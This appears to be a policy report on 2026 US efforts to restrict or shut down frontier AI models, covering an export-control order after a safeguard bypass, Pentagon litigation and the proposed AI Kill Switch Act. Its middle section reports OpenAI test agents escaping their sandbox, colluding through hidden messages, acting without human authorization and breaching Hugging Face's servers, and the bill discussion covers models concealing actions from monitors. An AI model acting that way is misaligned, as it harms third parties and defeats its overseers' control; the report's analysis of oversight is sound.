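The government's concern began with the underlying model's hacking abilities, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using them. Sacks said that the bypass amounted to making a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. At a House committee in July, a lawmaker asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler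 replied that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call, S&P Global reported.

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could also write the same exploit demonstration. The company said that new releases of frontier models would essentially stop if the government applied this standard to everyone.

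Anthropic's first public statement, on June 12, was incomplete, though. It described a demonstration that had identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, but Anthropic did not mention exploit code until June 30. The omission matters less if a small model can write the same code. The evidence that one can comes from Anthropic's own tests, but Commerce has published no evidence against it.

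CAISI's researchers reportedly thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. When lawmakers asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models. If the researchers did hold that view, the government's case for an emergency order looks weak, unless officials had other evidence.

They may have worried more about future bypasses than about this one. Anthropic concedes that probably no model can resist every jailbreak, and a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos 5's full abilities would be far more serious than Amazon's. A classifier trained on the reported technique does little against an unknown one. The commitments to monitor for new risks and report them are more relevant to that worry, but they are the vaguest part of the settlement.

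In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In an essay that month, Amodei had proposed letting the government block a frontier model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protections against political favoritism. Commerce's letter had a similar result without the outside assessment or the protections.

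### Is using a hosted model an export?

Claude's customers receive only text, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The main legal question about the June letter is whether providing this access counts as an export, and no court is known to have answered it.

BIS's past advice supports the view that export controls do not cover remote use of a model. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown noted that the opinions were still on the bureau's website and that companies widely rely on them. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Its supporters evidently thought that BIS lacked this power, though Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm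 powers that an agency may already have. An article in War on the Rocks, citing an analysis in the *Harvard Law Review*, noted that when a foreigner prompts a model on American servers, the software never leaves the country.

Rozenshtein separated three things that Commerce might have been trying to control. Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but restricting them would affect some of Anthropic's staff and hardly any customers. A model's outputs might also qualify, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which can include cyberattack tools. If a model explains how to build such a tool, it may be exporting technology when a foreigner reads the answer. But most of Fable 5's answers had nothing to do with cyberattacks. To justify banning all foreign access, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards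 could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, the factual point the two sides disputed.

Mayer Brown raised two further problems. The regulations cover technology "required" to develop, produce or use another item, but Lutnick did not identify any such item. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but his letter also covered users in Canada and Britain. The firm did think the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

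The four members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had followed the Act's procedure. When the department identifies an emerging technology for control, the Act provides for an interagency process and public notice.

These objections would be hard to pursue in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions under it from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its statutory powers, but judges seldom accept the statutory argument if the agency's reading of the law is at all reasonable.

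Legion LegalTech, a litigation technology company with employees in Canada, tried that argument. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that the company claimed, among other things, that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Commerce withdrew the restriction a week later, so the government had a good argument that there was nothing left for a judge to decide. Legion could reply that Lutnick had reserved the right to impose the restriction again.

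### A power without a standard

Rozenshtein's article appeared on June 15, three days after the letter. He considered the order's legal basis plausible, and more plausible than the basis for the Pentagon's earlier action against Anthropic. He mainly criticized Commerce for having no standard for using the power. It had acted on disputed facts against one company, and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. He argued that if the government was going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should specify when and by what process the government may do so.

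This criticism holds even if Commerce was right about the law and about Fable 5. OpenAI, for example, could not have learned from the letter how serious a bypass must be before the government restricts a model, or whether it would get time to repair one. Within two weeks, at officials' request, OpenAI was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 to partners known to the government. That weakens the suspicion that the administration cared only about Anthropic, but Anthropic had received an order with criminal penalties rather than a request.

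Without waiting for Congress, Commerce could have published a standard that showed every developer where the threshold was. Mayer Brown suggested that once BIS had identified the technical features that concerned it, the bureau could publish a temporary control in the regulatory category it keeps for newly identified technologies.

Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, but he told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's voluntary process for new models. Such a threat is most useful to an agency when companies can't predict exactly what will trigger it, which may be one reason Commerce has been slow to define the standard.

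### The Pentagon's attempt to exclude Anthropic

Commerce's letter came three months after the Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic from its supply chain. The Pentagon dispute concerned what the government could buy, not whether the public could use a model. Courts have examined that dispute much more closely than the June order, and their rulings suggest how they might treat another such order.

The Pentagon wanted contract terms allowing all lawful uses of Claude, and Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On February 27, after the company refused a final demand, Defense Secretary Hegseth went beyond the president's ban on federal use of its products by announcing that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and barring military contractors from doing any business with it. He then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under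 two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Lin also found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the first law, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. She noted that days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the Pentagon. Her ruling also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

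On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second designation, by two votes to one. That designation was based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought Congress had meant the law to cover sabotage and deception, not a supplier that openly enforces its contract.

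On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law.

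If Commerce reimposed its license requirement, Anthropic could claim retaliation, because the Export Control Reform Act does not shield Commerce from constitutional claims. Lin's ruling would help, and Hegseth's public celebration of the June order might too. But Anthropic would have to show that its speech motivated Commerce. The government would point to Amazon's report as an independent reason for the requirement, and the Washington appeals court has accepted a similar explanation from the Pentagon.

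The litigation also produced some evidence about shutdown capability. The Pentagon feared, among other things, that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to Claude once it is running in a national security system. The appeals court majority thought the company could still shape each new version's behavior through training. Under either view, Anthropic could not stop a copy already running on a classified network, so a shutdown order would have to go to whoever runs that network.

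### What the letter told engineers to do

As journalists and lawyers have described it, the June 12 letter required Anthropic to keep both models away from anyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident, unless Commerce had granted a license. To block only those people, Anthropic would have needed to verify the nationality of every user and employee. Business customers and cloud companies would have needed to run the same check on their own users and send the result with each request.

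Greenberg Traurig advised customers' engineers to find every tool that could call the two models, including software that automatically switches to the newest model, and to disable or redirect each one. The firm also suggested recording when access stopped and which model they used instead.

None of the known terms deals with containment. Lutnick restricted who could use the models and apparently did not tell Anthropic to stop inference, halt training or isolate the machines. Anthropic could probably have complied while American employees kept running both models on its own servers. If a model had copied itself to another computer in the United States, it probably would not have broken the order unless a foreign person gained access to the copy.

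The order's known terms also did not require Anthropic to build a control that could stop a model within a set time, or to show that such a control worked. The 90 minutes that Spencer Fane reported was a one-time deadline for cutting off foreign users.

There was no published test for restoring access. Lutnick referred to "appropriate safeguards" on June 26 and to diversion risks on June 30, but there is no known measure of either. The only number is Anthropic's figure of more than 99%. The company has not said how many attempts that figure covers or what score would have been too low, so another developer could not use it to tell whether its own model would pass.

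## July 2026: the AI Kill Switch Act and the breach that prompted it

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require the largest AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models, and would let DHS order a shutdown after a serious incident. It would not require anyone to keep a model contained. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The sponsors cite that breach and the Fable 5 episode in June as reasons to pass the bill, but it is unclear from the wording whether it would have covered either one.

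### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must attack flawed software and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure its models' maximum hacking ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. The test machines had no direct internet access, but the agents got around that restriction by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service the machines shared, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

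Similar behavior had appeared during training in May and June, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. A team at the company noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know that the agents had been cooperating. Staff rebuilt the shared service and testing resumed, but by July 8 the agents were exchanging messages again.

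Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and some looked for answers on other companies' systems. Others declined to take part. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's machines because no person had authorized it, but went ahead after another agent posted a "go".

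Hugging Face later counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The hacking did not raise their test scores. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer but expected the grading software to check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

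Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, with no sign of tampering with its public models. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

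OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then the agents were taking over part of OpenAI's research network, where they could read 956 stored passwords and other secrets, Axios reported. OpenAI linked the two intrusions on July 20 and disclosed them publicly the next day.

OpenAI was able to stop its agents and began ending the test runs on the day of the alarm, but it hadn't known before then that there was anything to stop. It has software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

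In its first account of the breach, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. By August it had concluded that the unreleased model, an internal research prototype, caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol agents had reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data to a public page. Lieu's announcement of his bill mentions only GPT-5.6 Sol, but the bill is harder to apply to the prototype because much of the bill's coverage depends on whether a company sells access to a model.

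### The draft and the introduced bill

The House draft of the bill on Lieu's website is stamped July 13, 2026, the last day of the attack on Hugging Face and three days before the public heard about it. The breach therefore can't have shaped the draft, though it gave the sponsors a strong argument and probably affected the timing.

The Congressional Record (2026) shows that Lieu introduced the bill ten days later for himself and Moran, and that it went to the Homeland Security Committee. The official title in the U.S. House of Representatives record matches the draft's word for word. The draft's main figures also match those in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), which described the text on the day of introduction. The introduced bill may still differ from the draft in smaller points of wording, and some of the legal questions depend on single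 words.

### Which models and companies the bill would cover

A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. DHS would calculate that value from prevailing US cloud computing prices, so a system could be covered even if its developer used its own chips and spent less than $100 million.

The amount of computing needed to reach the threshold would change with prices. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, $100 million buys about 33 million chip-hours, which is 10,000 chips running for 139 days. At $2 an hour, the same chips would have to run for 208 days. The draft does not specify whether DHS should use the price at the time of training or the current price. It also does not specify whether the computing used for a base model counts toward later versions built on it.

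A "covered entity" is a company that operates the technology or a system that incorporates it, offers the technology to third parties through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that threshold. An organization is exempt if it runs or offers the system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use.

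A company could meet these conditions without having developed the model, so a cloud provider that earned enough from hosting somebody else's model could be a covered entity. A developer that only published its model's weights for download would probably not be covered, since it would not be operating a service.

DHS, acting through CISA, would have to update both definitions by regulation within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. It would have to consider the cost to small businesses, the need to cover work with national security implications, and how companies make model weights available. The draft sets no limit on how far DHS could move the dollar thresholds. This flexibility would help the law keep up as training gets cheaper, but a company near a threshold could not plan more than a year ahead.

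### What a company would have to be able to do

DHS would have to issue a second set of regulations within 90 days, requiring each covered entity to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference
- end user access
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the technology down

The draft does not explain how shutting a technology down differs from stopping inference. A shutdown might also include halting training or disabling the software that lets an agent act. The regulations would have to specify what a shutdown includes, how fast it must be, and how a company would prove that it works.

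Either the company or DHS could identify accounts and patterns of use to suspend if they pose a risk of a covered incident or of a violation of the law or the company's terms of service. "Pattern of use" is potentially the most useful category, because a company that could recognize and block one kind of hacking request across all its accounts would not need to turn the model off for programmers and students. But the draft only requires the company to be able to make these suspensions. Outside an emergency order, it does not clearly oblige the company to suspend an account when DHS flags it.

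When DHS writes the rules, it would have to consider several milder measures but could leave them out. They include throttling a model, restricting one of its abilities, and moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) nevertheless presents throttling as something developers would have to be able to do. DHS could also leave out fallback to an earlier version, although a hospital that depended on a model would need a replacement more than a fast off switch. DHS would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

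The 90-day deadline is short compared with the two years Congress gave CISA just to propose a rule under a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. CISA would also have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems, so the standards could arrive three months after the binding requirements.

Companies would have no duty to build anything until the regulations took effect. But the emergency power does not depend on those regulations, so DHS could order a shutdown as soon as the bill became law, even if the company had not built a way to carry it out.

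### What would count as an incident

DHS could issue an order only after one of four kinds of "covered incident":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down the system
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
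- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The draft gives four examples of loss of control. A system might disobey instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, change its own safety restrictions without permission, subvert the means of monitoring it or shutting it down, or get unauthorized access to its own weights.

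Ten deaths is a high threshold, but concealment and loss of control count even if they cause no harm. A coding agent that hides a failed check from the software supervising it has arguably concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism. If DHS read the definition that way, companies would have to report a lot of minor misbehavior, and DHS could find grounds for an order against almost any widely used agent. But a definition that required casualties would be useless against a system caught evading its monitors before it hurt anyone. A compromise would be to cover concealment only when it creates a risk of serious harm.

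The interference clause does not specify who or what must interfere, so an employee who blocked a shutdown would seem to satisfy it just as a model would.

None of these events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which developers deliberately provoke such behavior to study it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, said in the statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that models in controlled tests had tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Without the exclusion, a company would risk a shutdown order every time a test produced such behavior, and might run fewer tests.

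A covered entity would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The draft exempts nonpublic information in those reports from federal and state freedom of information laws, so outside researchers might never see it.

### How an emergency order would work

The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, would have to determine that a covered incident had occurred. The secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement.

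The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It may include any of the four actions that companies must be able to take, and the word "may" allows for others. For example, DHS could probably order a company to throttle a model or disconnect it from the internet.

The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of how the system has been running), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would have to verify that confirmation through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or other forensic work. DHS would also have to tell Congress what had happened and what actions it had ordered, but the draft sets no deadline for doing so.

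| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| DHS updates the definitions and issues the capability rules | 90 days after enactment, then every year |
| CISA publishes voluntary shutdown standards | 180 days after enactment |
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Company preserves records, notifies users and confirms compliance | As soon as practicable after the order |
| Company asks DHS to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
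| DHS decides | 5 days after the request; silence counts as refusal |
| Company asks the federal appeals court in Washington for review | 60 days after the order |

A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. If DHS ordered a shutdown at noon on a Monday and the company used its full 48 hours, DHS would have until noon the following Monday to reply, and the model would stay off all week. However, the draft does not require the company to wait for that reply before going to court, and a federal appeals court can normally suspend an agency's order while it reviews the case.

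These rights of appeal go well beyond any that Anthropic had in June. But like Commerce's letter, the bill sets no expiration date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, so a company that had fixed its model would have no defined test to show it had passed.

### What defiance would cost

The maximum penalty for violating the emergency provisions, such as by defying an order, is $20 million a day. For other violations, such as lacking the required capability or failing to report an incident, the maximum is $2 million a day. Before imposing a penalty, DHS would have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, then weigh its culpability, past violations and good faith in setting the amount.

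A company that barely met the $500 million revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the higher penalty would be ruinous. A company with annual revenue above $7.3 billion earns more than $20 million a day, and the largest developers already earn more than that. For them, paying the fine might cost less than losing the service.

As a stronger remedy, DHS could refer a violation to the attorney general, who could ask a federal judge to order compliance. The draft allows this even when a violation is about to occur. A company that ignored the order would face penalties for contempt of court, which the bill does not cap.

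The draft has a grace clause that applies to the whole section, including emergency orders, and could weaken it. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If DHS ordered a shutdown and a software bug made the company's off switch fail, the company would apparently owe nothing as long as it repaired the switch on the tenth day. A company that deliberately refused the order for the same ten days could owe $200 million.

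A judge might decline to extend the clause that far, since it seems aimed at small lapses. The drafters could also add a few words to exclude emergency orders from it. In the meantime, DHS could reduce the danger by requiring companies to test their switches regularly. Otherwise, a company might discover a defect only when it received an order.

### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

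If the bill had been in force in July, OpenAI could have raised two objections. The first is that the research prototype had no customers and no revenue. The bill's definition of a covered entity refers to a company that offers "such technology" to third parties and has earned $500 million from it. If applied to each model separately, that definition excludes both the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no revenue in 2025 because OpenAI only began releasing it in 2026.

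The wording also supports a broader reading. Once a company qualifies through any of its products, its duties extend to "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the definition of a covered technology does not mention release or revenue. OpenAI earned billions of dollars from older models in 2025. On this reading, the prototype would be covered if its development had used enough computing. OpenAI described the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but did not give a cost.

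The broader reading makes more sense, because the narrower one would exempt every model in its first calendar year, when its developer knows least about it. But a company facing a shutdown would have good reason to argue for the narrower one. DHS could settle the question in its first set of definitions.

OpenAI's second objection would be that the agents were taking a structured test. The best reply is that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's production servers were outside any environment OpenAI controlled. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test either. On this view, the exclusion stopped applying once the agents got out of the controlled environment.

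The draft does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the phrase must cover tests that don't meet the definition of red-teaming, including tests outside a controlled environment. That interpretation would protect a developer that released a dangerous agent onto the public internet and called it a test, so a court would probably prefer a narrower one. The sponsors could make the narrower interpretation certain by ending the exclusion when a system leaves the environment set up for the test.

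Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. If the exclusion applies to escapes, the bill would not cover several of the incidents closest to its definition of loss of control.

DHS would also have had to match the breach to one of the four triggers. No one has reported deaths or $100 million in damage. Loss of control is the closest fit, but it requires an unintended goal. Most of the agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, though by unintended means. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access for the group, which is easier to describe as a new goal. Agents also gained administrator powers that no one had granted them, and if they used them to change safety restrictions, that would match one of the draft's examples.

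Even if every condition had been met, an order would have achieved little. Until July 20, no one had identified the company responsible, so DHS would not have known where to send the order. By then Hugging Face had expelled the agents and OpenAI had begun stopping the tests.

The reporting duty might have done more. The exclusion for testing does not mention training, and the first unauthorized messages and internet connections occurred during training runs. An OpenAI team saw some of that activity in late May. If the activity was a covered incident and the team's knowledge counted as the company's, the 15-day deadline for a report would have fallen by mid-June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. To write the report, someone might have had to explain what the agents were doing. However, the draft does not specify whose awareness starts the 15 days, and in this case the people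 who saw the signs were not the ones who could have acted on them.

### Would it have covered Fable 5?

Fable 5 was new in June and had earned Anthropic nothing in 2025, so the narrower reading of the revenue test would have exempted it until at least January 2027. Under the broader reading, Anthropic's revenue from older models would have made the Act apply to Fable 5.

The triggers are a bigger obstacle. The government was worried about people misusing the model, and Fable 5 had helped Amazon's researchers with hacking because they asked it to. It did not resist a shutdown or hide from a monitor, and no one has reported that it caused a disaster. The government could argue that Anthropic never intended the model to pursue such a goal, but by that reasoning every successful jailbreak would be a loss of control. Amazon's work might also count as structured testing.

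Misuse could become a covered incident once it had caused enough harm. The damage trigger applies to conduct that "a developer or operator" did not intend. If a criminal used a model to disable hospital networks and caused $100 million in losses, the trigger would probably apply because the developer did not intend the result, even though the criminal did. For Fable 5, the trigger would not have applied until after the attack that Commerce wanted to prevent.

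The sponsors' announcement describes the bill more broadly. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill addresses the problems behind both incidents, as well as future cases in which a deployed model "has insufficient guardrails". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act on a credible risk of catastrophic harm. But the draft uses the words "credible risk" only in listing what DHS must consider when designing the required capabilities, and it allows an emergency order only after an incident has occurred.

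The bill also leaves the Commerce Department's export powers intact. An administration worried about a new model could still send a letter like the one in June without having to identify an incident or answer an appeal within five days, so officials in a hurry would have good reason to prefer it. To make the bill's protections reliable, Congress would also have to limit the use of export law for domestic shutdowns.

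### The missing duty to contain

The phrase "controlled environment" appears once in the draft, in the definition of red-teaming, where it helps determine which events are exempt from the emergency provisions. No clause requires a developer to test its models in such an environment.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the bill would require companies to be able "to contain or shut down" their most powerful systems. The draft supports the "shut down" part of that description. Some of the capabilities it requires could limit the damage from an escape, but a company could have all of them and still let an agent with hacking skills run on a network with a path to the internet.

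DHS would have trouble filling this gap by regulation. The bill directs DHS to require the listed capabilities and incident reports, and a court might object to added rules on isolating test machines or protecting credentials. The voluntary standards would cover shutting systems down. DHS might be able to order a company to isolate a model, but only after an incident.

A requirement to monitor agents during internal tests and stop them when the monitor raises an alarm might have come closer to preventing the breach. OpenAI had the software for this but had left it off. A company could do the same and still comply with the bill, since the draft mentions monitoring mechanisms only to penalize systems that evade or subvert them.

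### The case for the bill and the objections

The sponsors argue that AI companies are selling agents that can act on their own, and that no federal law requires the companies to keep a working means of stopping them. This is a strong argument for the first half of the bill. Even if DHS never issued an order, developers would need a way to stop their agents in their own emergencies.

Moran and several supporters also presented the bill as good for business. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compared shutdown controls to brakes, which let people drive faster. He expects developers with reliable controls to win customers and enter riskier markets. That may be true of hospitals and banks. But if customers already rewarded such controls enough, the bill would be unnecessary, so the argument is better for reassuring companies than for justifying a mandate.

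The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. As the sponsors describe it, the result is about what companies should be able to do, so it is weaker evidence that voters want to let the homeland security secretary issue orders.

In an article defending the bill, Lieu compared that power to the government's power to recall contaminated food and dangerous products. He called the response "graduated by design", with a shutdown only when nothing less would work. The proportionality requirement supports that description, although the draft does not make DHS try a milder measure first. The comparison with food is less favorable to the bill. The Food and Drug Administration can order a recall before anyone falls ill if food is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, but it must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily.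 Lieu's bill does not let DHS act on a likely harm, and it does not give the company a chance to act voluntarily first.

Other critics think a mandatory kill switch would itself be dangerous. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* warned that it would threaten critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption device for which the government would have held spare keys. The comparison is imperfect, because H.R. 9917 would leave the switch with the company and give DHS no technical access to it. But a control that can stop a widely used model everywhere would be an attractive target for hackers, and the draft does not require companies to secure it. DHS would have to consider disruption to infrastructure when writing its rules, but the clause on emergency orders does not repeat that requirement.

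The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which an AI system has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A kill switch that depended on those passwords would fail. Keeping the switch on separate systems that the model cannot reach would solve this problem. DHS could require that, although the bill does not mention it.

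In October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticized lawmakers' interest in kill switches more generally, arguing that it remained "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 resolves the first question by giving the decision to the homeland security secretary. People may reasonably object to giving one political appointee that much power, but a court could review the decision.

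The bill deals less well with their question about justification, because its triggers include trivial acts of concealment but exclude a credible warning of mass casualties. Proportionality would restrain a shutdown over trivial concealment, but it would not help DHS act on such a warning.

The bill is also vague about what an order would turn off. DHS would address the order to "the covered entity at issue" and could tell that company to shut down the technology. If a cloud provider were running its own copies, DHS might need to find that the provider was also a covered entity and send it a second order. A copy on a customer's private network could be beyond the reach of both orders. An order could also end a service that users abroad depend on without giving them any right to challenge it. Foreign governments were already uneasy about this when Lieu introduced the bill. Politico noted a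 report from the day before that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on US technology.

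## Competing bills and the prospects for a law, July to December 2026

H.R. 9917 has not moved since Lieu introduced it in July. On November 30 it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Moran was its only cosponsor at introduction, and it has no known Senate companion. There is no public sign that anyone has tried to attach it to the annual defense authorization bill or to the spending bill Congress must pass by December 11 to keep the government open.

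Lieu first called for the bill to pass in 2026 in an August television interview, which his website posted under the title *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). On November 9 he said Congress could still pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress. On November 18 House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, but he doesn't take it up until January. Until then, Republicans decide which bills reach the House floor.

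The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires. Lieu could introduce the same text again the next day, but it would get a new number and start over in committee.

With so little time left, the bill would need a shortcut. The House can pass a bill without a committee vote if two-thirds of the members voting agree, and the Senate can pass one immediately if no senator objects. The Senate route is harder. Because H.R. 9917 amends the Homeland Security Act, it would ordinarily go to the Senate homeland security committee, whose chairman, Rand Paul of Kentucky, blocked a similar bill in September. The bill would also give new power to CISA, an agency with opponents in Congress. Objections to CISA had already helped hold up the long-term renewal of a law on sharing information about cyber threats, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan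 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### What each bill would stop

At least six other bills deal with stopping, testing or reporting on advanced AI. They differ most in who would decide that a model has to stop.

| Bill | What it would stop or require | Who decides | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Shutdown or restriction after an incident | Homeland security secretary | In House committee |
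| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Suspension or restriction when a catastrophe threatens | Commerce secretary | In two House committees |
| AI Emergency Button Act | An off switch for advanced models sold in the US | The company | Blocked in the Senate, September 16 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | No deployment without taking part in federal testing | Energy Department runs the tests | In Senate committee |
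| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | No release until the National Security Agency has had 21 days' access | The company, after the wait | Introduced |
| Sanders and Casar bill | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Congress, in the statute itself | Introduced |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports of serious incidents | No one | Introduced in June |

### The Senate's off-switch bill

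John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The company would decide when to use it. On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Paul objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). One objection blocks a unanimous consent request, so the Senate never voted on the bill, and its level of support among senators is unknown.

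Paul thought an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into their tools for analyzing prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Cost and revenue thresholds like those in H.R. 9917 would address much of Paul's objection because they exempt small developers, but they would not help a doctor whose prescription software runs on a model that its developer has switched off.

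Kennedy's bill would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems but would not let the government order them to do so. That makes it easier for Republicans to accept, but it would have changed little in either of the summer's incidents. In June, the administration complained that Anthropic had declined to withdraw a model, and the bill would leave that choice with the company. In July, OpenAI could already stop its agents but did not know that it needed to.

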